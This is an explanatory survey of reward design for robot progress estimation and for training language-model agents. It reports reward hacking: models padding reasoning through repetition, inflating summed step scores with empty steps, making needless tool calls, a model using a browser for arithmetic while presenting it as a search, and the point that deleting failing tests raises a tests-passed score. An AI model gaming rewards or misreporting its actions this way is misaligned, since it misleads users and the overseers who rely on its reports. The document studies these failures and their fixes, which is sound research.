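| Change between two images | 10 percentage points further than before | Errors add up over a long chain of changes |
| Comparison | The second attempt got further than the first | Training needs a number, not just an order |
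| Subtask plus local progress | One fold finished, the second half done: 1.5/3 = 50% | Picking the wrong subtask can shift the estimate by a third or more |

### Elapsed time as the label

A progress model needs labeled examples, and scoring every video frame by hand is slow. Many teams therefore let the clock supply the labels:

1. They collect videos of successful attempts.
2. They label frame t of a video with T frames as t/T, so the labels rise evenly from 0 to 1.
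3. They show the model a frame, or a few frames, together with the goal, and train it to predict the label.
4. On a new attempt, the model's predictions serve as progress estimates.

This takes almost no effort and works well if every attempt advances at a steady pace, but as *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "time is not progress". Suppose one robot grasps the towel after 10 seconds and finishes after 30, while another fumbles the grasp until second 40 and finishes after 60. Both robots have made the same progress when they grasp the towel, but the label is 10/30 = 0.33 in the first video and 40/60 = 0.67 in the second. A model trained on both will predict about 0.5. In the second video, the label also rises from 0.17 to 0.67 between seconds 10 and 40, while the towel lies flat on the table.

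A model that sees only one image can partly avoid this problem, because it can't tell how much time has passed. If the robot drops the towel, the image looks like the early frames of other videos, so the estimate should fall. A model that sees the whole video so far can predict the labels more easily by estimating how long the attempt has lasted.

The usual test of a progress estimator checks whether the order of its estimates matches the order of the frames, so a model that only tracks elapsed time gets a perfect score. The test also penalizes a model that correctly lowers its estimate after a mistake.

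### Few mistakes to learn from

Successful videos contain few setbacks. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark to address this shortage. It has 3,156 recordings of a real robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles, with each stage and mistake labeled. Only 263 recordings contain a mistake, and even those end in success. The labeled mistakes make up about 1.3% of all frames.

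Most of the mistakes came from the robot's own attempts. When people controlled the robot throughout, 18 of 1,953 parcel recordings and 66 of 959 bottle recordings contained a mistake. When a policy handled the bottles and a person stepped in to correct it, 179 of 244 recordings contained one. A progress model trained only on expert demonstrations therefore has few examples of the situations a learning robot gets into.

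Some teams play successful videos backwards to create examples of falling progress. A video of a robot placing a bottle in a basket, played backwards, looks like a robot carefully lifting the bottle out, whereas a real mistake is more likely to be a dropped bottle or a gripper that closes on nothing.

In the benchmark's labels, progress falls throughout a mistake at the same rate it had been rising, but never below zero. It then rises again to reach its usual value at the end of the stage. A long mistake therefore lowers progress more than a short one, regardless of how much work it undoes.

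REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If two stages look alike, the model may give equal probability to 0.2 and 0.7, and the mean, 0.45, would fit neither stage. REMORA therefore picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this method gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 when the same model reported the median. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same labels, had an error of 0.035 but was better at putting the frames in order of progress.

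### Labels built from subtasks

Dividing a task into subtasks limits the error from using elapsed time to measure progress. Feng and colleagues used a large vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to divide about 400,000 robot recordings into subtasks. Each subtask's share of the total progress is proportional to its duration divided by the average duration, with that ratio kept between 0.75 and 1.25. If three subtasks take 10, 10 and 40 seconds, elapsed time alone would give them 17%, 17% and 67% of the progress. The limits change this to 27%, 27% and 45%.

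Within a subtask, the label rises in proportion to how much the image changes, so a pause adds almost nothing. But the formula sums the size of each change regardless of direction, so it measures path length rather than displacement. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, all three movements raise the label.

The trained model, ProcVLM, lists the remaining actions before estimating progress. On a set of real-robot successes and failures, it initially ordered the frames of successful attempts poorly, with a correlation of 0.49. Training on one successful example per task raised the correlation to 0.91 and reduced the error in locating where failed attempts went wrong from 0.200 to 0.124. Robometer, a larger progress model that had seen no examples of these tasks, had a similar error of 0.122, but ProcVLM was clearly better at telling success from failure.

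Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, label setbacks explicitly. For a task with K subtasks, of which k are finished, they define progress as

P = (k + p) / K

where p is the progress within the current subtask, from 0 to 1. People mark where each subtask ends and which stretches of video show poor execution or a loss of progress. The label rises 20 times faster during normal execution than during poor execution. When the robot physically fails, for example by dropping a part, p returns to 0 but k stays the same.

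In one of their examples, a robot assembles a model airplane in nine subtasks. It has finished six and is inserting a screw. After about 8 seconds it is 88% of the way through this subtask, so P = 6.88/9 = 0.76. Then it drops the screw, and P falls to 6/9 = 0.67. The robot picks up a drill, holds it over the empty hole and puts it back, none of which raises P. It finally inserts the screw after 37 seconds, and P reaches 7/9 = 0.78.

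The benchmark's rule would give different labels for the same video. If all nine subtasks had equal weight, progress would fall from 0.69 to 0.63 over the 19 seconds of the failure, which is below the 0.67 for six finished subtasks. An error such as 0.033 therefore measures how closely a model matches one definition of progress, and errors from different papers aren't directly comparable.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether estimates fall after a failure and rise again on recovery. A clock scores 0% on this test. By the paper's formula, random estimates would pass about 60% of the time at the test's rate of one estimate per second, because the lowest of several random numbers is often below both the number before the failure and the one after the recovery. Robometer did no better than chance when trained with its original labels, scoring 60% on the airplane and 49% on a model car. With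 the new labels, it scored 70% and 85%.

On 50 tasks that it hadn't trained on, Grana had a typical error of 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer. It is weakest at choosing the subtask. On the ten-part car, which it also hadn't trained on, it chose the correct subtask 69% of the time, and its typical error was 1.38 subtasks. When GPT-6, a much larger model, chose the subtask and Grana estimated only the progress within it, the error fell to 0.49 subtasks. Using GPT-6 for both gave an error of 0.52, but each estimate took about 42 seconds instead of 0.16.

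### From an estimate to a reward

The table compares four ways to turn an estimate into a reward, with γ = 1 and no other rewards. "Gains only" ignores every fall in the estimate, and "new records only" rewards the amount by which the estimate exceeds its previous best.

| Behavior | Estimate at every step | Signed change | Gains only | New records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in 10 equal steps, which ends the episode | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
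| Stay at 0.9 for 100 steps | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6 for 100 steps | 55 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Stay at 0.5 for 100 steps while the estimate flickers between 0.48 and 0.52 | 50 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |

If the reward at each step is the progress estimate itself, the robot does best by lingering just short of completion, because finishing ends the reward. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*. When they used a progress score directly as the reward, the total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell. Rewarding the change in the score avoided the decline.

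If the program counts only gains in estimated progress, noise in the estimate produces reward, as it did with the screen of static. In the last row, a robot that does nothing receives twice as much reward as one that finishes the task. If the program also subtracts losses, the false gains and losses cancel over the episode, leaving at most the difference between the first and last errors.

However, they don't cancel within a single step, which makes learning harder. In the bottle benchmark, an average attempt has about 580 labeled frames, so progress rises by about 0.0017 per frame. From one frame to the next, the slope of SARM's estimates changed by an average of 0.0166, about ten times as much. REMORA's changed by 0.0057, partly because it rounds to steps of 0.005. A reward for the change since the previous frame would therefore be mostly noise or rounding. Comparing frames further apart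 helps because real progress over 20 frames would be about 0.034, while the error still comes from only two estimates. When Cao and colleagues use Grana for reinforcement learning, they add up the changes over 20 steps, which has nearly the same effect.

A lasting error can be harmless too, provided it depends only on the state. Suppose the model overestimates progress by 0.3 whenever the gripper hides part of the towel. Moving the gripper in front of the towel earns 0.3 too much, and moving it away loses the same amount. The mistaken estimate is a different potential, so the robot gains no net reward by returning to the state where it started.

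The robot can gain reward by ending the episode in a state that looks finished but isn't. Suppose a bunched-up towel looks 90% folded, and a real fold earns a bonus of 5. Bunching the towel always earns 0.9. Trying to fold it properly earns 1 + 5 = 6 if the robot succeeds and, say, 0.3 if it fails. Bunching therefore earns more on average until the robot succeeds in more than about 11% of its folding attempts. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, as the theorem on potential-based shaping requires, cancels the 0.9. The reward formula in *Grana* omits this correction and also leaves γ out of the difference.

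If a model has learned to estimate progress from elapsed time, its estimate rises while the robot stands still, so even a reward for signed change in the estimate reinforces waiting. The error doesn't cancel because elapsed time never decreases.

### One demonstration and a confidence gate

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to withhold reward when the progress model's estimate is uncertain. Their model compares five-frame video clips. They trained it on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles to distinguish clips of the same moment from clips of other moments, other videos or the same moment played backwards. For a new task it needs only one successful demonstration, which the program cuts into overlapping clips numbered in order.

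During training, the program compares the robot's latest clip with every clip of the demonstration and finds the best match. It then applies two tests:

1. The match must be good enough. Each clip of the demonstration has its own threshold, set slightly below the best score that the clip gets when the program compares the demonstration with itself.
2. The matching clip must come later in the demonstration than any the robot has matched so far.

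The robot receives 1 point if both conditions hold. Otherwise, it receives no points and its record does not change. This is a best-so-far reward, which does not penalize setbacks.

Time still affects this reward. If the demonstrator was slow at some stage, that stage has more clips and therefore offers more points. A robot that matches ten clips in turn earns 10 points, while one that jumps straight to the tenth earns 1. In simulation, a penalty of 0.5 per step encourages the robot to move faster.

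Under this rule, a false match can prevent the robot from being rewarded for later progress. Suppose the towel is 30% folded but the robot's clip matches one from 80% of the way through. The robot earns a point it doesn't deserve, and then nothing for the real progress between 30% and 80%. Yang and colleagues compared several progress models on a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth, rewarding new records in each case. With the confidence test, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one, compared with 82% to 97% as much under four other models. Without the test, the same model was the worst in this example, and the failure received 1.89 times as much reward as the success.

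They then trained a real two-armed robot, starting from a policy learned by imitation. The table shows successes in 30 trials after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Reward for success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

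RARM helped most with folding clothes, where the robot succeeded too rarely to learn much from its successes. In the hand-over task, the robot did worse with Robometer's estimates than with no progress reward.

The evidence that RARM helps robots recover from disturbances is weaker. In a test that pushed a simulated arm 20 centimeters off course, policies trained with RARM succeeded 48% of the time and those trained with Robometer 24%. Without the push, they succeeded 96% and 49% of the time, so the push roughly halved both success rates. RARM also has trouble with tasks that repeat a movement, because the same clip can match several points in the demonstration.

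### Copying only the actions that helped

Progress estimates can also guide imitation. A successful recording may include fumbled grasps and pointless movements, and a robot that copies everything learns those too. Cao and colleagues give each recorded action a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how much the estimate rose or fell. After training on successful recordings with these weights, a robot assembled the airplane in 75% of trials and the car in 67%, compared with 50% and 42% when it copied all actions equally. Each policy had only 12 trials per task, so each gap is three successes. Feng and colleagues used ProcVLM to mark the useful parts of 50 demonstrations of stacking bowls. At the end of training, the robot scored 83%, including credit for partial success, compared with 71% without the marking.

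A model that scores a robot's attempt after it ends can use later frames to score earlier ones, whereas a reward given during the attempt can depend only on the frames recorded so far.

### Potentials from pretrained models

In a simulator, a program can read the position of every object, so a language model can write the progress measure as code. Zhang, Gao and colleagues ask GPT-4o, in a single request, to list the subtasks and write two functions, one that identifies the current subtask and one that calculates overall progress, Φ. The reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a bonus for success. The policy also receives a short description of the current subtask, such as "grasp object".

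On two of the harder simulated tasks, this method succeeded almost every time, while the baselines succeeded less than 15% of the time. The paper repeats the proof of the potential-based shaping theorem, but that proof doesn't show that the language model's function measures progress well. The method also needs exact object positions, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a small vision-language model picks the image in each pair that is closer to the goal. A second network learns a potential from these choices. The potential stays below 0.9, less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and is zero when an episode ends.

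Across seven tasks, between 48% and 75% of the model's answers were correct, while always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Training with the potential still beat training on success alone in most tasks. When the researchers instead used the learned scores directly as extra reward, the robot settled on worse policies in three of the five main tasks.

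In a door-opening task, they also replaced the model's answers with ones they controlled. Even when every answer was wrong, the robot eventually learned the task, consistent with the theorem. On average it did better than with no shaping, perhaps because the wrong potential made it explore more. The robot learned faster when at least 60% of the answers were correct.

A robot can also combine progress estimates with a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. In another experiment by Cao and colleagues, a robot assembling a toy tractor stops when its estimated progress stalls or when it seems to have skipped a subtask. The world model then generates short videos of four possible continuations. Grana scores the last frame of each, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. This raised the number of completed tractors from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10 without further training of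 the policy. The method depends on accurate video predictions, since a video that wrongly shows a wheel in place would get a high score.

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses general knowledge to judge what an agent has already achieved, rather than predicting the future as the word "world" might suggest. The tests covered household tasks and science experiments in simulated worlds, where the agent chooses its actions as text. Without extra training, seven pretrained models averaged 93% accuracy at judging which of two situations was further along in a task, and 75% at placing a situation on a list of milestones taken from one successful example of each task.

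Zhao and colleagues train agents with the potential-based reward but discount later rewards by a smaller factor, γρ. The intermediate potentials then don't fully cancel, as also happens when a designer leaves out γ, so the agent earns more for reaching milestones early and keeping them. The researchers do this deliberately and accept that shaping may change which policy is best. In six comparisons with training on final success alone, their method raised the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

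## Language models paid for length, steps and tool calls

Each action a language model takes adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, to its text. In the usual setup, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the discount factor is usually 1, and the reward usually comes only at the end, for example for a correct answer.

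In this setup a model's text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state as a robot does when it completes a circle. Repeating a sentence puts the model in a new state. A search for closed loops would therefore find none, even if every repetition earned reward. With γ = 1, the hundredth repetition would earn as much as the first, and only the length limit would stop the total reward from growing.

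For a language model, the equivalent of motion can be tokens, reasoning steps, edits to a file, or tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a search engine. A training reward can favor more of these in several ways. The designer may reward them directly to encourage careful work. The program may add up a positive score for every step. The designer may also leave them out of the reward, so that needless activity carries no penalty.

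### Longer reasoning

Models often solve harder problems when they write out more reasoning first, which is one reason to reward length. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tests rewards for longer responses and for more "reasoning actions", up to a cap on the number of actions. It reports that models exploited rewards biased towards length.

Reasoning can also grow longer when length is not rewarded. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained two models on mathematics problems with a single reward, 1 for a correct answer. Both models' reasoning grew until it exceeded the length limit, and their accuracy fell.

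Yeo and colleagues then made the reward depend on length L:

r = r_L + (r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max)) / 2

Here r₀ is the reward at zero length and r_L is the reward as the length approaches the limit, L_max. The reward for correct answers fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, which favored brevity. For wrong answers it rose from −10 to 0, to encourage longer reasoning when the model was unlikely to be right. Reaching the limit incurred a penalty of 10 points.

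The table shows the rewards for a limit of 14,336 tokens. The last two columns give the average reward if the model is right 50% or 95% of the time at every length.

| Length | Correct | Wrong | Average, 50% right | Average, 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 | −3.34 | 1.33 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 | −1.75 | 1.18 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 | −0.16 | 1.02 |

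Extra length raises the reward for a wrong answer ten times as much as it lowers the reward for a correct one. Padding that doesn't improve the answer therefore raises the average reward whenever the model is right less than 10/11 (about 91%) of the time.

This reward made training more stable and improved test results. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

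The researchers added a penalty for repetition. When a sequence of 40 tokens reappears in a response, the penalty subtracts 0.05 points for each token in the repeat. A model that repeats a 200-token passage loses 10 points, as much as it could gain by lengthening a wrong answer. The penalty shortened the reasoning and improved test results. It catches only exact repetition, so a model could still pad its answer by rewording the same thought.

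The penalty worked better with its own discount factor of 0.999 or 0.99, probably because this tied it more closely to the tokens that had caused it. The reward for correctness needed a factor of 1. When both factors were 0.99, accuracy on a set of 500 problems was 47.9%, down from 50.4% before reinforcement learning. At that setting, a token written 1,000 tokens before the answer gets about 0.004% of the reward, and the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer.

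Yeo and colleagues also tried a reward that rose with the length of a correct answer, from 0 points to 10, with no penalty for wrong answers. Answer length then grew extremely fast.

### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

Another way to guide a model is to score each step of its reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a second model to score each step between 0 and 1 for correctness. The total reward was the sum of these scores, plus 5 points for a correct final answer.

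Since no score is negative, an extra step never lowers the total. The model learned to write many tiny steps, some just a single word or an emoji. On a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, its steps included "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "nothing", which scored 0.13. The total reward was 146.42, so the 5 points for a correct answer hardly mattered.

How Gao and colleagues trained the scoring model helps explain the high scores. They labeled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A pointless step usually doesn't prevent those attempts from succeeding, so it can get the same label as a useful one. The scores therefore measure whether a step does harm, not whether it brings the solution closer.

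Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

r = min(s − η, 0)

A good step then earns nothing and a poor one costs something, so the model can't gain by adding steps. The second repair, which they call Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, and the one before it earns its full score. For a solution with n steps, the total is

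(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (sₙ₋₂ − sₙ₋₁) + sₙ₋₁ = s₁

Every score except the first cancels, as the intermediate positions do when a robot is rewarded for its change in position. The table applies the three rewards to an invented solution whose five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. It leaves out any reward for the answer.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Clipping, η = 0.8 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
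| Five sound steps | 4.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The same, then ten empty steps scoring 0.2 | 6.4 | −6 | 0.9 |
| The same, then ten repeats of a step scoring 0.9 | 13.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

Delta subtracts the later step's score from the earlier one's, the reverse of a progress reward. This makes sense because each score rates a single step rather than the state of the whole solution. From any step before the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score, so a step gains nothing from the number of steps after it.

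In terms of potential-based shaping, Delta uses a potential over actions, equal to minus the step's score, with γ = 1. Training never adds the potential back, so the scores can still change which policy is best. Their effect is limited because they add at most 1 point to a solution's total, while a correct answer earns 5.

Gao and colleagues compared the rewards by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark of competition problems.

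| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and summed scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, clipping and Delta | 31.44% |

The repairs prevented the collapse but improved little on rewarding only correct answers. With both repairs, five of the six models tested did 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points better than with that reward.

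Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step was less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty could still favor repetition. For example, with a penalty of 0.3, each repeat of a step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.6 to the total reward. As with the loops on the grid, the penalty has to exceed the loop's reward per step to prevent this, but a penalty that large also makes the net reward for useful steps negative.

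### Tool calls that cost nothing

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions using tools such as databases and molecular calculators. Each question came with a reference list of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward measured recall, the share of the reference calls that the model had made. Any other calls did not affect it.

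The model trained on recall made 18.33 tool calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It made nearly all the calls it needed, but 97% of its attempts used up the budget without giving an answer. The reward depended only on the calls, so repeats neither raised nor lowered it, and failing to answer carried no penalty.

Dariani and colleagues then added precision, the share of the model's calls that were on the reference list. They combined the two measures into a standard score called F1:

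F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question needs three calls, a model that makes 18, including the right three, has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29. A model that makes only the right three has an F1 of 1. With three different rewards based on F1, the model averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and always finished. Only the reward changed in training, so this is good evidence that the model had made excess calls because the earlier reward didn't penalize them.

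Fixing the number of calls didn't guarantee better answers. In another experiment, Dariani and colleagues trained a model based on Llama 3.1 to copy worked examples, then trained it with an F1 reward. Its F1 for choosing tools rose from 94.75% to 95.93%, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 69.5% to 64%. That drop is 11 questions out of 200 and could be chance, but nothing in the reward would have prevented it.

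*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) identifies the same problem in a reward for covering a list of reference steps. Each extra tool call is another chance to match a step, so the reward encourages the model to make more calls.

A reward based only on the final answer neither rewards tool calls nor discourages needless ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a model can use web search on a mathematics problem it could have solved unaided and still receive the full reward.

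### A browser used as a calculator

Needless tool use has also appeared in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do arithmetic and presented this as a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behavior in the study.

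Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often the behavior occurred in later models. The rate per 100,000 responses was 11.0 for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800 for the latter. Before looking at the real figures for GPT-5.4, they had the model answer messages from earlier conversations and, from its responses, predicted a rate of 1.7, which was their largest error.

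OpenAI classifies the behavior as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A reward for any browser use could explain it, because doing a sum in the browser is easier than researching a question and both count as browser use. But OpenAI's post doesn't identify the reward responsible or compare training with and without it, so the evidence linking the behavior to a particular reward is weaker than in the chemistry experiment.

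### More turns and worse single steps

Some agents come to depend on having many turns even though their reward doesn't count turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents only for eventually completing a task. After training, the agents did much better than before when they had plenty of turns, but with few turns they improved less and sometimes did worse than before.

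Zhu and colleagues also compared single actions by giving the original and trained agents the same situations. On a programming task, they scored each action by the share of tests the code passed. The trained agent acted better than the original in only 46.8% of situations, but when the researchers had inserted a mistake beforehand, it acted better in 67.3%. During training on this task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

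This looks more like the effect of a missing per-turn penalty than of a reward for activity. With γ = 1 and no such penalty, an agent that makes a mistake and repairs it receives the same return as one that gets the code right at once. The same was true of the robot that backtracked on its way along the line. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test a per-turn penalty, so their results don't establish that its absence is the cause. They instead varied the number of turns allowed during training, which improved results across budgets and reduced the decline in step quality.

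### Bonuses for correct answers that used a tool

Designers can encourage a model to use tools by adding a bonus for tool use that applies only when the final answer is right. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), on models that work with images, includes such a bonus. A model can't earn it by calling tools forever, because it has to stop and answer correctly.

However, the model can earn the bonus even when the call doesn't help. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a correct answer with a tool call earns 1.5. A model that is right 90% of the time without tools averages 0.9 points. If it adds a pointless call and is still right 90% of the time, it averages 1.35. Even if calling the tool made it less accurate, it would earn more with the call as long as it answered more than 60% of questions correctly.

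*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained a model with a reward that combined correctness with a conditional bonus for successful tool use. Over training, the share of attempts in which the model used a tool rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally.

A better test of a tool is whether attempts that use it succeed more often than attempts that don't. *Thinking with Programming Vision* makes this comparison to find helpful optional tools, then adds a bonus to every successful attempt that uses one. The comparison can identify a tool that helps on average, but the bonus also goes to attempts that would have succeeded without the tool. The paper still reports reward hacking during training.

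### When a penalty stops useful work

A penalty can discourage needless activity, but it can also suppress useful activity, just as penalizing effort can make a robot stand still. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists too few or overly short steps among common forms of reward hacking, alongside meaningless repetition.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.05. On a hard question, a model has a 2% chance of being right if it guesses after 200 tokens and a 30% chance if it reasons for 8,000. Guessing earns 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 points on average, and reasoning earns 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The model therefore scores higher by guessing, and the more it guesses during training, the less practice it gets at solving hard questions.

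Penalizing length only when the answer is right removes this incentive. The careful attempt is then worth 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.18, and the guess about 0.02. However, wrong answers can then be any length without penalty. Yeo and colleagues also reduced the reward for correct answers as they got longer. Their problem with repetition came from the part of the reward for wrong answers, which penalized long ones less than short ones.

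*S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images. An early version of its reward penalized tool calls by giving a perfect tool score to attempts with none, and the model learned never to use a tool. The revised version gives no points for zero calls, the full score for one, and less for two or more, plus a bonus for using any tool. The model stopped avoiding tools, but the revised reward favors exactly one call whether a question needs none or three.

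Other designs penalize only the calls beyond a limit. *Synthesize and Reward* sets the limit slightly above the number of calls in the reference solution. *Diversity Over Frequency* describes a rule that subtracts 1 point for each call after the first N. Such limits avoid penalizing useful calls, but they also let the model make wasteful calls without penalty until it reaches the limit.

The most selective approach penalizes only unnecessary calls. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a smaller language model judges whether each call was necessary from the question, the type of tool and the input. A call counts as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. Unnecessary calls carry a penalty of 0.5, and necessary ones get no bonus, so extra calls that merely look necessary don't raise the reward.

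This depends heavily on the judge. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalties add up, two unnecessary calls cancel it. A call that the judge always rejects is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. The definition of an unnecessary call also refers to a competent model, so the judge may penalize a weaker model for using a calculator it needs.

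### Coding activity and software releases

Activity can also be a misleading measure of work when no training reward is involved. Suppose a team of programmers starts using AI and then makes three times as many code changes but only 1.5 times as many software releases, so that each release takes twice as many changes as before.

Some of the extra work may be useful, since a release can be larger or more reliable than the last, and new code may still be waiting for review or testing. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a developer can publish many small ones that nobody uses. But measured by code changes alone, the benefit of AI would be a 200% increase, four times the 50% increase in releases.

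## Net progress for language-model agents

Suppose a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, sees them fail and undoes the edit. The files are as they were, but the transcript now contains three more actions and their results. Whether the agent has looped depends on whether its state is defined as the files or the transcript.

In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the agent's state is the transcript, but the tests that decide success check only the environment, such as its files, regardless of how the agent got there.

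If γ = 1 and the state is the transcript, a designer can write any reward as a change in potential, because the potential can be the total reward so far. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for each tool call is the change in Φ = 0.1 × (number of calls in the transcript), and an agent that makes 100 calls still earns 10 points. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode would remove those points. Without that correction, the rewards around a loop cancel only if the potential depends on something that can return to an earlier value.

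Files can return to an earlier state, but they are only part of the agent's situation. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) took an attempt at a household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and inserted four useless steps into the agent's history without changing the simulated house. Of 50 continuations, 82% succeeded with the clean history and 58% with the padded one. The test used only one attempt, but a gap of that size would rarely arise by chance. A potential that depends only on the house would not penalize those four steps.

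The state can also be what the agent has learned so far. In the example, the agent has learned that one fix doesn't work. Learning this has value the first time, but none if the agent repeats the loop. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, define such a state exactly for a small task in which an agent calls tools to identify a hidden target. An ideal agent needs only the probability of each possible answer, the number of calls left and the remaining budget. The probabilities can return to earlier values, but the agent can't recover budget it has spent.

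### Four candidates for the potential

The table lists four ways to measure how far along an agent is.

| Potential | Formula for Φ | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked milestones | Sum of each milestone's weight × how fully it holds now | Milestones that busywork can satisfy |
| Tests passed | Tests passed / all tests | A sound rewrite that breaks most tests until it is finished |
| Chance of success | Probability of eventual success, given the history | A predictor that can't tell good early steps from bad ones |
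| Information about the answer | Average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, given the history | An agent that finds the evidence and still answers wrongly |

Milestone rewards need a check on what the agent achieved. *What Broke & Why* describes a failed bug-fixing run in which the designers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. This gave the training method score differences to learn from and allowed the run to continue. The model responded by making more edits and running more tests, but it didn't fix the bugs. *SpeechGym* (2026), a paper on training voice agents, adds 0.1 points for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. Failed attempts at the task then get different scores, but a tool call can succeed without being useful.

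The share of tests passed, Φ, is harder to raise with busywork, as long as the agent can't change the tests. If 18 of 20 tests pass at the start, fixing the bug raises Φ from 0.9 to 1, but so does deleting the two failing tests. Φ also stays at 0.9 while the agent is correctly working out the cause of the bug.

For questions with a known answer, the training program can measure how much each turn helps the model reach it. *TreeHCA* (2026) appends a request for the answer to the transcript and calculates the average log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer's tokens. A turn's score is the change in this average. If the answer is a single token and a search raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.4, the score is ln(0.4/0.02), or about 3.0. If a misleading page lowers the probability, the turn's score is negative. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses the probability instead of its logarithm, so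 the same search would score 0.38.

Finding information doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. *CIGPO* (2026) analyzes 3,972 attempts. Those with correct answers gained an average of 4.06 points of information, those with wrong answers 2.10, and those that broke the required answer format 2.97. An agent could therefore earn about half the information reward of an average correct attempt and still be wrong, so the final answer needs its own reward.

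### Paying for a better chance of success

The probability of success falls when the agent makes a serious mistake, even if the attempt looks nearly finished. Suppose the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, falls to 0.3, and then reaches 1 when the agent succeeds. Rewarding each change gives +0.3, −0.2 and +0.7, for a total of 0.8. An attempt that starts at 0.2 and fails totals −0.2, whatever happened in between.

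The chance of finishing correctly depends on which model continues the attempt. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained models on mathematics problems and measured progress as the change in the chance that a separate model, called the prover, would finish correctly. Using the model being trained as its own prover would add nothing, because standard training already estimates how much each step changes that model's expected success.

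A very weak prover fails whatever step the model takes, so its chance of success barely changes. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, so it can't distinguish steps either. For example, it is as likely to succeed after the model merely restates the question as before. The best provers lie in between, and some are weaker than the model they help to train. In reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues report that accuracy rose by more than 6% over rewarding the final answer alone, and that training needed five to six times fewer samples.

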